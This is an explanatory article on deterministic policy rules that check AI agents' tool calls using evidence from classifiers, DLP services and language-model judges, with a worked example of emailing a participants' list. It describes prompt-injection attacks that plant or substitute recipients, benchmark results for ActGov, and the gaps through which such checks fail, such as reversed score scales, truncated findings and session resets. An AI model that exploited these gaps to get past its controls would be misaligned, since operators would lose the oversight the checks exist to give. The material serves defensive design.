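# Classifiers and Model-Based Judges as Evidence for Deterministic Policy Rules

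## Agents, policy rules and the evidence they need

An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are ordinary programs for sending email, querying a database, moving money or editing a record. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The surrounding software then runs the tool with those arguments.

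Some tool calls do damage that nobody can undo, so operators increasingly check calls before they take effect. The check applies policy rules, which are written conditions that yield a verdict when a program applies them to structured facts. "No payment above 5,000 dollars" and "no personal data to an outside address" are both policy rules. The program that evaluates the rules is called a policy engine, and common ones run rules written in the languages Rego or Cedar. A verdict can allow the call, deny it, allow it with a warning, transform its content (for example, by blanking a column) or escalate it to a person. These policy engines are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output.

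Evidence is any structured fact that a rule receives about the action, its content or its context. For the payment rule, the evidence is a single number in the tool call. The personal-data rule is harder to apply because a person or program must first read the file and decide whether its contents count as personal data. If a trained model makes that decision, the rule is still exact but the fact it receives may be wrong, so the rule's value depends heavily on the source of its evidence.

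### The check before the call

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes one such arrangement, the Open Agent Passport. The software that runs the agent has a hook that pauses it before every tool call, and the tool runs only if the policy engine returns "allow". In the sample rules for refunds, the engine denies the call if the amount exceeds a limit, or if the currency or reason code is not on a permitted list. The hook lies outside the model's reasoning, so an attacker who persuades the model to request a transfer still needs the engine to allow it. Uchibeke tested this with a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attackers manipulated the model successfully 74.6% of the time; under a restrictive one, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. This is a vendor's own test, and the result doesn't show how much useful work the restrictive policy would also have blocked.

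Traditional access control checks whether a credential may call a resource, but takes no account of what the agent has already read. Microsoft gives an example in its announcement of the Agent Control Specification, an open format for policy checks on agents. An agent can harmlessly use a Slack access token to post a meeting summary, but the same token becomes a danger once the agent has read a confidential document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore places the check on the action, so an agent with lawful access to a file still needs permission to send it. Its policy engine also receives facts that older access control lacked, such as the value of the action and whether the instruction came from the user or from content the agent had retrieved.

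Sources use different names for the verdict that a call needs a person's decision. Uchibeke calls it "escalate" (though the reference implementation does not yet support it), *Agentao* (2026) calls it "prompt", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it "review". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) calls it "approve", which is easy to misread because it means that someone with authority must still approve the call. AOS can also attach obligations to a verdict, so a single verdict can allow a call on certain conditions. *Agentao* layers its policy, running hard safety checks before the ordinary rules so that a broad "allow" does not override the safety checks.

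The argument for deterministic policy rules rests largely on audits. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody could verify an audit log if the same steps could lead to different decisions on different runs. With a deterministic function, an auditor can recompute the decision from the agent's path so far, the proposed step and the shared state at that moment. A language model can still evaluate the agent, because the call to that model becomes another step in the path, and the rule takes the path as input.

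### Enforcement, decision and information points

The terms for the parts of such a system predate agents. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard from the industry body OASIS, defines a language for access rules and divides the work among three main roles. The policy enforcement point intercepts the request and carries out the decision. The policy decision point evaluates the rules, so it corresponds to the policy engine. The policy information point supplies the values of attributes, which are characteristics of the subject, resource, action or environment that a rule can refer to.

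A request moves through these parts in a fixed order:

1. The enforcement point passes the request to a translator, the context handler, which puts it into a standard form and sends it to the decision point.
2. If the decision point needs an attribute that the request lacks, the context handler fetches the value from an information point.
3. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (the evaluation ran into an error), sometimes with obligations.
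4. The enforcement point fulfils the obligations and lets the request through or stops it. If it does not understand an obligation, it must deny access.

For an agent that sends email, the enforcement point is the hook in front of the sending tool, and the information points might include the staff directory and the document store.

XACML also allows rules about what a resource contains. OASIS's example is a privacy rule that lets people read the records about themselves, so the rule must find the person's name inside the record. This works only for XML documents, where a rule can point to a field by its path. For any other file, the rule has to rely on named attributes that come from elsewhere. A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), extends content rules to other structured formats such as JSON. XML is now just one way of writing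 ACAL, and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) specifies it. Even in these formats, a path that leads a rule to a particular field cannot establish that the phrase there reveals an illness. The ACAL draft also lets the enforcement point itself supply attributes, which suits agents well because the software at the hook often holds the record of the agent's earlier steps.

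Standards for the message between the enforcement point and the decision point are also starting to cover agents. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) announced a finished standard for that message in January 2026, and Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, show how to fit a tool call into it. Their draft translates calls made over the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, into four fields. In their example, the subject is alice@example.com, the action is get_customer, the resource is customer cust-12345, and the context consists of the agent's identity and a case number. All of these values come from the login token or the call. They are enough to decide whether Alice's agent may open this customer's record, but not to apply a rule that depends on the record's contents.

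### Evidence from outside the request

Rules that draw on outside evidence also predate agents. *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020, describes networks that don't trust users or devices merely for being on the inside. A policy engine grants or denies access by running what NIST calls a trust algorithm. Its inputs include the request itself, with details such as the requesting device's software version, a database of users and their privileges, a database on the state of the organisation's devices, and the requirements set by the resource's owners. The last input is threat intelligence, meaning feeds about current attacks and malware. NIST expects an outside service to control these feeds in most cases, so the engine acts on some facts that the organisation did not establish.

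The algorithm can use its inputs in two ways. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions and grants access only if all of them hold. A score-based algorithm gives each source a weight, computes a confidence level and compares it with a threshold for the resource. NIST prescribes no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum of the inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$,

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

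with access if $s$ exceeds the threshold $t$. Below the threshold the engine denies the request or grants less, for example reading without writing.

Rules that use a list of criteria and rules that use a score are both deterministic once the inputs are fixed, but errors affect them differently. With a list of criteria, one false alarm blocks a request that every other fact supports. With a score, several reassuring facts can outweigh a correct alarm. NIST expects both kinds to need a tuning period, during which wrong settings deny requests that should be approved.

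A separate choice is whether the algorithm uses history. NIST's example is a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An algorithm that evaluates each request separately may flag nothing, because every request is within the employee's role. A contextual algorithm, which tracks recent behaviour, can send an alert. History matters for agents too, because the reason to distrust a message may be something the agent read several steps earlier.

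### A spreadsheet and an outside address

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the list of participants in a training day to the venue. The agent opens the venue's website to find a contact address, finds the list on the company's drive, and proposes this tool call:

```
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "events@harbour-hall.example",
    "subject": "Participants, 12 November",
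    "attachments": ["participants.xlsx"]
  }
}
```

A crude rule could check only the recipient's address. In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent runs under a rule that denies every recipient outside the company. Such a rule is easy to evaluate, but here it would block the task the employee wanted done. A rule that allows the harmless version of this email and blocks the harmful ones needs at least five facts.

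The tool call includes the recipient's email address. A program can compare its domain with a list of domains belonging to the company or its approved partners, without any interpretation.

The stored sensitivity label is a mark, such as "public" or "confidential", that a person or program has attached to the file. The document store returns the label exactly as stored, but whoever applied it may have chosen the wrong one.

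Checking whether the cells hold personal data sometimes requires a person or a model to read them. A program can find email addresses by their form, but a column of dietary requirements may reveal an illness or a religion, and a column headed "Notes" may contain anything.

The agent may also have encountered a prompt injection, which is text written in a document, web page or message to redirect a model that reads it. The agent's log shows that it opened the venue's page, but cannot show whether a sentence on that page was meant to make the agent send the list to another address.

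Finally, the system must determine whether the user asked for this recipient. If the employee had typed the address, comparing two strings would be enough. But the employee wrote "the venue", so something has to connect that phrase with events@harbour-hall.example.

*MetaPermit* (2026) gives an example of a problem similar to this last one. A language model infers attributes of each proposed call, including whether the tool suits the task and whether the inputs match the user's request, and the system then applies a fixed list of rules in order. In the example, the user's task is a refund, so a money transfer is legitimate in itself, but an attacker has substituted another recipient and a subject line that discloses information. The first three rules let the call pass because the request is clear enough to act on and the tool is the right one. The fourth rule blocks the transfer because the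 inputs do not match the request. The system can also tell the agent which recipient the request does not support. A ban on the transfer tool would have stopped the genuine refund too. The finer rule avoids that, but it depends on the model noticing the substitution.

Designers disagree about whether a policy rule should depend on a model's output. Uchibeke keeps models out of the evaluation entirely and lists attacks through content among those the system does not defend against. The sample passport has a setting that forbids personal data, but a rule could enforce it only if another component reported that a call contained such data. *VeriGuard* (2025) instead uses a component based on a language model to read an agent's data, which may be unstructured, and fill in the arguments of a policy function whose code has already passed verification. Oracle sells a similar design, in which a language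 model extracts the facts from a user's request and a fixed JavaScript function applies the business rules. Oracle advises checking the function's input values first when a result looks wrong, which is sensible because a function that has passed all its tests can still receive a wrong value.

### Detectors, classifiers, DLP services and judges

A detector is any component that inspects content and reports a finding. The simplest detectors match patterns. For example, a detector for card numbers might combine an expression that describes their format with a check-digit test that excludes most random strings of digits. Such detectors are as deterministic as the policy engine, but they still make mistakes. They can flag an order number that looks like a card number, and they can miss people's names because no pattern covers them all.

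A classifier is a trained model that assigns content to categories its developers chose in advance, usually with a score. One classifier might sort web pages into those with and without an injection; another might mark passages that concern health. A score is not a yes or a no, so a rule also needs a threshold, the score at which it starts to treat the finding as true. Microsoft adds that classifiers often see only an isolated piece of text, without the tool that is about to run or the labels on the data. The participants' list, for example, is unremarkable as text, and a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell that the list is about to leave the company.

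A data loss prevention (DLP) service finds and labels sensitive data and can stop it from leaving an organisation. Companies ran these services over their email and file storage long before they had agents. A DLP service typically contains many detectors, some of them pattern matchers and others trained classifiers. For the spreadsheet, it could supply the stored label and a fresh finding about the cells, which are two of the five facts. The label and the finding can disagree, for instance when someone added the dietary column after the file was labelled.

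A judge is a language model prompted to answer a question about an action or a text, such as "Did the user ask for this file to go to this address?" An operator can change the question without training a new model, and the judge's input can include the employee's request, the web page and the tool call together. That makes it the natural candidate for deciding whether "the venue" and events@harbour-hall.example are the same party. A judge outputs text, so the operator has to restrict it to a fixed set of answers before a rule can use them. If the judge reads the venue's page, any injection there reaches the judge as well as the agent.

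## How a detector's output reaches a policy rule

Before a rule can consider the dietary column in the spreadsheet, some component has to read the file and record its finding as a named field with a value. Vendors have built this step in several ways. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), released in June 2026, describes it in enough detail to follow a single tool call from start to finish.

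### One email through the Agent Control Specification

ACS fills the role of XACML's policy decision point, and the host, the software that runs the agent, is the enforcement point. Microsoft defines eight points in an agent's run where the host can ask ACS for a verdict: at the start and end of a session, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and just before the final answer is sent. The participants' email needs the check before a tool call, which ACS calls `pre_tool_call`.

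The host first passes in a snapshot, a JSON document with everything a rule might need. That can include the proposed call, the user's role, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data the agent has read and any approvals. ACS keeps nothing from one check to the next, so if the host leaves the venue's web page out of the snapshot, the rule cannot take that page into account.

A configuration file called the manifest determines what happens to the snapshot. According to Microsoft's developer overview, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the manifest names the tools, the annotators and the policy for each intervention point. An annotator is a component that supplies findings, and it has one of three types: `classifier`, `llm` (for a judge) or `endpoint` (for an external service, which could be a DLP service). An annotator runs only at the intervention points that list it, and each list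 entry has a `from` path that points to the part of the input the annotator should read.

The ACS runtime looks up the value at that path and passes it to a dispatcher, which is host code that calls the classifier or model and returns the result. The runtime writes the result only under `annotations.<name>`, where `<name>` is the annotator's name. A personal-data classifier therefore cannot change the recipient's address or overwrite the judge's answer, even if an injection in the file has corrupted its output, though its own finding can still be wrong. Because the dispatchers belong to the host, the operator can largely decide what a finding looks like.

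The policy engine then receives all of this in one object. For the participants' email, that object might look like this. The layout is Microsoft's, but the contents of the snapshot and the annotations are illustrative.

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": {
      "to": "events@harbour-hall.example",
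      "subject": "Participants, 12 November",
      "attachments": ["participants.xlsx"]
    }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "attachment_text": "Name, Email, Dietary needs ...",
    "request_and_recipient": {
      "request": "Send the participants' list to the venue",
      "recipient": "events@harbour-hall.example",
      "recipient_found_on": "the venue's website"
    },
    "ifc": { "source_labels": ["general"] }
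  },
  "annotations": {
    "personal_data": { "score": 0.91 },
    "recipient_requested": { "value": "yes" }
  },
  "tool": { "name": "send_email", "clearance": "internal" }
}
```

The facts about the email enter this object by different routes. The recipient's address comes directly from the tool call, under `policy_target`. The file's stored label is in the snapshot, because ACS relies on the host to track labels and has a fixed place for them (`ifc`, for information flow control). A rule can compare those labels with the tool's clearance in the manifest. One annotator has to judge whether the cells hold personal data, and another whether the user asked for this recipient. A third could report injections in the venue's page.

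The engine returns one of the five verdicts, with an optional reason code and message. ACS does not block anything itself, so a host that ignored a "deny" would send the email anyway. On "escalate", the host has to pass the call to an approval system, or block it if there is none. On "transform", it has to use the changed content instead of the original.

Microsoft's marketing piece *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) counts classifier endpoints and language-model judges as part of "deterministic control logic". The developers' overview is more precise, stating that the verdict is the same whenever the manifest, the snapshot, the mode and the dispatchers' outputs are the same. The last condition matters a lot here because the score for the spreadsheet is a dispatcher's output.

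### An illustrative manifest and rule

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* contains a working manifest and Rego rule for an email tool, with a warning that the format may still change. The tutorial uses no annotators; the manifest below adds two to the same pattern. It is an illustration that nobody has run. The blocks `annotators` and `annotations` and the key `from` are part of ACS, but the names and paths are examples, and a real manifest would also need the connection settings and the judge's prompt. For brevity, it assumes the host uses this manifest only for calls to `send_email`.

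```
# Illustration
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata:
  name: participants-email
policies:
  email_policy:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy
    query: data.email_agent.verdict
annotators:
  personal_data:
    type: classifier
  recipient_requested:
    type: llm
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy:
      id: email_policy
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
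    policy_target_kind: tool_args
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args
    annotations:
      personal_data:
        from: $.snapshot.attachment_text
      recipient_requested:
        from: $.snapshot.request_and_recipient
tools:
  send_email:
    type: Tool
    id: send_email
    clearance: internal
```

The rule itself is a separate file in the `policy` folder:

```
# Illustration
package email_agent
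import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "escalate",
                    "reason": "needs_a_person"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@company.example")
} else := {"decision": "deny",
           "reason": "recipient_not_requested"} if {
  input.annotations.recipient_requested.value == "no"
} else := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.annotations.recipient_requested.value == "yes"
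  input.annotations.personal_data.score < 0.5
}
```

The engine tries the conditions from top to bottom. An email to a colleague goes through without further tests. An email to an outside address that the user did not ask for is blocked. If the user did ask for the address and the classifier's score for personal data is low, the email also goes through. Any other email goes to a person, which is the default set on the first line. With the values above, the user asked for the recipient's address but the score is 0.91, so someone has to check the list before it is sent. That person might delete the dietary column and send the rest.

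Every line of this rule is exact, but the rule depends on two fields that it doesn't define. Nothing in the file explains what 0.91 measures or what the classifier read.

### AgentCore Policy and Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a comparable service generally available in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against Cedar rules before the tool runs. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that those rules could now use Bedrock Guardrails, a set of detectors for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information.

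The main difference from ACS is that the rule itself names the detector. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a page of the developer guide, gives this example of a rule against violent messages (with the long identifiers cut):

```
forbid (principal, action == ..., resource == ...)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(
    ["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.userMessage]
  )["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.7"))
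};
```

The `when guardrails` clause specifies the detector (`ContentFilter`), the category, the field to inspect and the threshold. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, traced a request at run time. The gateway intercepts the request, the policy service calls a separate detection service named InvokeGuardrailChecks, and the resulting score is used to evaluate the Cedar rule. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the detection service only returns a number between 0 and 1, and the caller sets the threshold and decides how to respond.

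A reviewer can thus see what the detector inspects and where the threshold lies in one statement, whereas in ACS they have to read both the manifest and the Rego file. ACS is more flexible, because its annotators can be anything the host can call. The guardrail clause offers three functions: `ContentFilter`, `PromptAttack` and `SensitiveInformation`. These could check the participants' email for an injection and for certain kinds of personal data, but they can't determine whether the user meant to send it to this recipient.

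AgentCore denies any request that no rule permits, so Jinno had to add a general `permit` before ordinary requests could pass. One matching `forbid` still overrides every `permit`. A third kind of rule, `suppressOutput`, checks the response after an action has finished and withholds it if it breaks the policy. Jinno used it to hold back answers that contained an email address. `suppressOutput` wouldn't help with the spreadsheet, because the venue would already have the email by the time the rule ran.

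Dogwood, a newer rule language, also lets rules use the agent's history as evidence. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reported in August 2026 that AgentCore already supported it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, one Dogwood rule can combine the contents of the current request, earlier events in the session and signals from what AWS calls information providers, such as Guardrails.

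AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a transfer only if an account lookup within the last hour returned the same account number. This stops the agent from paying into an account the model made up. A similar rule could require that an earlier lookup returned the email address, but its safety would depend on which lookups it accepted. The agent found the venue's address on a web page, so a rule that accepted any lookup would also accept an address that an attacker had planted on that page. A rule that accepted only the company's own supplier directory would be safer, but it would reject the address of every venue that isn't listed there.

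The caller can also control the history that a rule checks. AWS warns that its example limit of three transfers in five minutes does not protect against a determined caller, because the caller chooses the session identifier and can start a new session, where the count begins at zero.

### Firewall fields and service policies

Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps works at a web firewall, which screens requests before they reach an application. Its detectors write their scores into fields of the request, and a special value marks requests without a score. The operator writes firewall rules that test these fields like any other property of the request.

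This suits a company that already runs its traffic through such a firewall, because the rule's author needs only a field name and a comparison. But a firewall in front of an application covers what arrives there, so it could score the employee's message to the agent but would not normally cover the venue's page, which the agent fetches later, or the email that follows. A hook before the tool call can better check both, if the host has kept the page.

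Operators can write Databricks service policies as SQL, Python or judge policies. An SQL condition is enough to test whether the recipient's domain is on a list. Python allows longer calculations, such as the check-digit test for card numbers. A judge policy puts the question to a language model. A reviewer can therefore tell from a policy's form whether a model's judgment is involved, which is harder to see in a Rego rule that tests `recipient_requested.value`. The form does not show what information the judge received.

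### What an evidence record must state

In all four designs a finding arrives as a value in a known place. What the value means is mostly a matter between the person who set up the detector and the person who wrote the rule, and these are often different people. An evidence record closes that gap by storing the meaning next to the value. For the spreadsheet it might look like this (an illustration, and none of these vendors prescribes the format):

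```
"personal_data": {
  "question": "Do the cells contain contact details or
               information about health or religion?",
  "value": 0.91,
  "value_type": "confidence",
  "scale": "0 to 1; higher = more certain that they do",
  "inspected": {
    "file": "participants.xlsx",
    "file_hash": "9f2c...",
    "sheets": "all",
    "truncated": false
  },
  "source": "cell-classifier 4.2",
  "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:07Z"
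}
```

A rule needs only the value to make a decision. The other fields let the rule's author write the right comparison and let the host or the rule reject a finding that does not fit.

Field names tend to be broader than the tests behind them. In Microsoft's tutorial, the rule blocks an email with the reason `external_recipient_blocked`, but it only tests whether the address ends in `@example.net`. That is fine for a tutorial with one outside address, but an operator who copied the rule would think it blocked all external recipients, and it would still let the list go to harbour-hall.example. The same can happen with a detector. Suppose a field named `personal_data` comes from a guardrail set to look for email addresses and phone numbers. A sheet with names and dietary needs but no contact details would then be marked as containing no personal data.

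A detector's score can measure how serious something is or how sure the detector is that it is there. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, the scores for harmful content and prompt attacks measure severity, meaning how strongly the text matches the category, not how certain the model is. Only the sensitive-information check returns a confidence score. However, the detection service's field for violence is `severityScore`, as AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry* confirms, while the Cedar rule tests `confidenceScore` for the same category. Someone who reads "confidence greater than 0.7" will probably think the rule blocks messages that the model is more than 70% sure are violent. Under AWS's definition, a mild threat could get a low score and pass, however certain the model was about it.

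Severity scores also take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In AWS's worked example, the operator starts with a threshold of 0.7 for violence, studies the scores from real traffic, and then enforces the rule at 0.65. If the Cedar rule receives the same six values that the detection service returns, this change has no effect, because no score lies between 0.65 and 0.7. To catch messages that score 0.6, the operator would have to set the threshold below 0.6.

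The six-step scale also makes one of Jinno's results look worse. With the threshold at 0.2, the gateway blocked a violent sentence in Japanese three times out of four and let it through once. Jinno suspects that the score fluctuated around the threshold. On a six-step scale, any change is at least a full step, so the score must have dropped from 0.4 or more to 0.2 or less. Four requests are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

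A simpler type error can occur in Rego, which allows numbers to be compared with strings and ranks any string above any number. If a dispatcher returns the score as the string `"0.2"`, the condition `score < 0.5` is false, and the illustrative rule above would send every requested outside email to a person for review. A rule that denied calls with `score >= 0.5` would deny them all. People would probably report these errors because their email would stop. If a high score meant safety, the same mistake would let every call through and might go unnoticed.

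**Scale and direction.** On AWS's scale, 1 is the strongest match and 0 means that the content is benign. Cloudflare's injection score runs the other way, so a low score means a high risk. If an operator moves a rule from AWS to Cloudflare and adjusts the threshold but leaves "greater than" in place, the rule will block harmless prompts and let attacks through. Testing a few ordinary messages would reveal the mistake if the rule were in force. But many operators would first run the rule in log-only mode, where the flood of matches may just look like a threshold that needs tuning. Combining scores from several detectors is riskier still, because an average of two scales that run in opposite directions is meaningless.

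The tool call for the participants' email contains the attachment's name but none of its cells. In the illustrative manifest, the classifier reads `attachment_text`, which the host must first extract from the file. If the manifest's author had written the path to the tool's arguments instead, the classifier would have received only an address, a subject line and the filename "participants.xlsx", and would have correctly found no health information in them.

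It is easy to give a rule the wrong path. One of AWS's example rules permits a transfer only if the guardrail finds no account numbers in `context.input.body`, but the inputs AWS lists for the transfer tool are two accounts and an amount, with no body. A path that doesn't resolve tends to get noticed. When Jinno wrote a rule whose path apparently failed to resolve for one target, AgentCore refused even harmless requests to that target. A path that resolves to the wrong text gives no such sign.

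A detector may also cover only part of the right text. In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, each sensitive-information finding has a type, a confidence score, the message it came from, and the positions of its first and last characters. The service returns at most 1,000 findings and sets a field named `truncated` to true if there were more. If a conference list has an email address and a phone number for each of 600 people, a perfect detector would have 1,200 findings, so at least 200 would be missing. This doesn't affect a rule that checks whether there is any personal data. But a rule that blanks out each finding and then sends the file would send 200 or more contact details unredacted, unless it also tests `truncated`. AWS suggests splitting long content into smaller pieces.

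A threshold applies to the detector it was tuned on. AWS promotes InvokeGuardrailChecks as sparing callers the work of creating guardrail resources and tracking their versions, and its example results contain no version field. Suppose a list file scores 0.8 in June and 0.4 in October, so that a rule with a blocking threshold of 0.5 silently stops blocking it. If the record includes the file's hash and the detector's version, the operator can tell whether the file or the detector changed. Without them, the two scores are hard to compare.

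A colleague may add the dietary column an hour after the scan. The file's name and stored score stay the same, so a rule that uses the score would allow the email based on a scan of the earlier version. Dogwood lets a rule include a time limit. One of AWS's examples permits an action only if another action finished successfully within the last five minutes. A time limit is a crude test for a spreadsheet, which can change within seconds or stay the same for years. Comparing the stored hash with the attachment's hash would show whether the file has changed since the scan.

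An auditor also needs the record to recompute a verdict later. But to protect personal data, Microsoft by default keeps the contents of annotations out of ACS's runtime logs, which contain the annotators' names, the decision and the reason code. An auditor could see that `personal_data` ran before the email went to a person, but not that the score was 0.91. A rule can attach an object to its verdict for the logs (ACS calls this object "evidence", although the rule produces it rather than receiving it). An operator could use it to log the score, the detector's version and the file hash without logging the cells themselves.

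## Recorded, judged and derived facts

The evidence record for the spreadsheet lists a classifier as the source of the score 0.91. A record for the recipient's address would list the tool call as the source, with no confidence score. A rule reads both values as ordinary fields, so its author has to check how each was produced to know which could be wrong.

A recorded fact is a value that a program reads directly from system state or from the tool call's arguments, such as the recipient's address or the file's stored label (which may itself be wrong). A judged fact is one that a classifier or language model infers from content, such as whether the file's cells reveal an illness. A derived fact is one that a program computes by logic from other facts. For example, "the recipient is outside the company" follows from the address and a list of the company's domains. "This email would send personal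 data outside the company" follows from that fact and the classifier's finding that the email contains personal data. Errors in the inputs carry over to derived facts, so the first statement can be wrong if the domain list is wrong, and the second can also be wrong if the classifier made a mistake.

### ActGov's records

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system built around much the same division. The system sits between an agent and its tools, and converts each proposed call and its context into a fixed set of records before any rule runs. Each record has a level. L1 records come straight from structured state, so they are recorded facts. L2 records require some understanding of text, and a language model picks the value for most of them. L3 records combine L1 and L2 values with AND, OR and NOT, so they are derived facts.

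Every record has a finite list of possible values. An argument's provenance (where its value came from) has six: the user named it, it came from a trusted document, it follows from the context of the task, it came from injected content, the model made it up, or its source is unknown. The model that fills in the record can pick the wrong value, but it can't return one outside the list, and it never decides whether the call goes ahead.

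For the participants' email, L1 records would show that `send_email` sends data out and whether the task permits that. The provenance of the address is an L2 record. The agent found events@harbour-hall.example on the venue's website, so the right value is presumably "follows from the context" if the page lists the venue's contact details, and "injected content" if an attacker planted the address there. The verdict could easily depend on which value is chosen.

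The appendix lists all 64 records, with 23 at L1, 6 at L2 and 35 at L3. It marks only nine of them as built with the help of a language model. But eight of the 19 policy rules, including the rule against targets that come from untrusted content, list at least one of those nine among their main records. The defence against prompt injection therefore relies heavily on these judged facts.

The levels are a little less tidy than they look. Two L2 records involve no language model. One of them flags input structured like a password or key, and it makes sense to treat its findings as fallible because any pattern matcher can be wrong. At L1, `permission_granted` is a simple lookup at run time, but the permission comes from the user's free-text prompt, which a person or program had to interpret before the lookup.

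### Three policy layers and an offline check

ActGov's rules form three layers. Task permissions block every tool and resource that the user's request doesn't need. Hard invariants apply to every task, and one of them forbids outbound actions whose target comes from injected content. Procedural obligations require ActGov to escalate the call or ask for approval in uncertain cases, such as when the agent got an address from a tool and nothing firmly connects that address to the task.

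A language model drafts the rules before deployment, using tool specifications, harmless tasks and records of attacks that got through. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then checks each draft against fixed safety assertions. For a set of records $r$ and a verdict $v$, it looks for a solution to

$$\exists r, v:\ \text{Domain}(r) \land P(r,v) \land \neg A(r,v),$$

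where $\text{Domain}(r)$ means that every record has one of its permitted values, $P(r,v)$ that the rules give verdict $v$ for those records, and $A(r,v)$ that the safety assertion holds. Any solution is a counterexample, a case where the rules give a verdict that the assertion forbids. Only a draft without counterexamples goes into use, after an administrator has confirmed it.

Suppose, for example, that the rules use three records: whether the call sends data out (two values), the recipient's provenance (six values) and whether an earlier step tied the recipient to the task (two values). That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 combinations. The assertion is that no data may go to a recipient that came from injected content. A draft rule allows any outbound call whose recipient an earlier step tied to the task, and no other rule denies such a call. Z3 would find the combination "sends data out, injected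 content, tied to the task", which the draft allows and the assertion forbids. The rule's author could then limit the rule to recipients that did not come from injected content.

Because the value lists are finite, Z3 checks every combination of values the records can take, but it cannot check whether the model picked the right values for a particular email.

### Attack success and lost work

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks of agents under prompt injection. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases in settings such as banking and travel. AgentDyn has 560, and its legitimate tasks often require the agent to take a target from a web page or message, as in the example of the participants' email. They used half of the attack cases to build the policies and the other half to test them. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, with human review.

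The table gives the results for agents running on the model DeepSeek-v4-pro. Clean utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and attack success is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

| Benchmark and defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, no defence | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.086 |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.007 |
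| AgentDyn, ActGov with AgentDojo policies | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.000 |
| AgentDojo, no defence | 0.878 | 0.839 | 0.061 |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.000 |
| AgentDojo, ActGov with AgentDyn policies | 0.224 | 0.302 | 0.000 |

On AgentDyn, ActGov cut successful attacks from about 24 to 2 out of 280 test cases. The agent also completed fewer tasks in clean runs, a drop equal to a sixth of all tasks. That loss is easier to justify where a single leak would be a disaster than where attacks are rare. The loss varied with the model. With Qwen3.6-flash, clean utility on AgentDyn stayed at 0.667 while attack success fell from 0.046 to 0.004.

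ActGov did much better on AgentDyn than the four other defences compared. Progent, which restricts the agent to a set of privileges, had a clean utility of only 0.217 there with DeepSeek-v4-pro. But on AgentDojo, Progent's clean utility with the same model was 0.816, higher than ActGov's 0.755, and it let 0.8% of attacks succeed.

The policies transfer poorly between benchmarks. With rules built on AgentDojo, the agent completed only a tenth of AgentDyn's clean tasks, so an attack success of zero means very little there. Even the 0.600 may be too high. Zhang and colleagues split AgentDyn by attack case, each of which pairs a user task with an injection, so the same user task can appear in both halves. All the clean-utility figures for AgentDyn are multiples of one sixtieth, and the benchmark has 60 user tasks, which suggests that the clean test included tasks the policy builder had already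 seen.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model makes fewer errors when it only has to pick values from short lists. That is plausible, but they give no figure in the main text or appendix for how often it picks the right one. The benchmark results don't measure this either. When ActGov blocks a legitimate task, the model may have misread the recipient's provenance, or the rule may be too strict. When an attack fails, an L1 record may have stopped it even though the model got the provenance wrong. An operator would have to label a sample of calls by hand and compare those labels with the model's values record by record, because errors compound when one rule depends on several judged facts.

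### A bank-support agent with and without a field

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, published in August 2026, reports an experiment that compares a rule on a recorded fact with a control based on a judged one. It describes a demonstration bank support agent that had two separate authorisation problems.

The bank required verified authorisation before anyone could read or change sensitive customers' data. The agent already had a sound check for this, but only for deposit accounts. The teams that later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records never connected their services to it. All the services attached a `risk_tier` field to their records, so Microsoft wrote one Rego rule for all of them, which applies when the tier is "high_net_worth", "vip" or "restricted".

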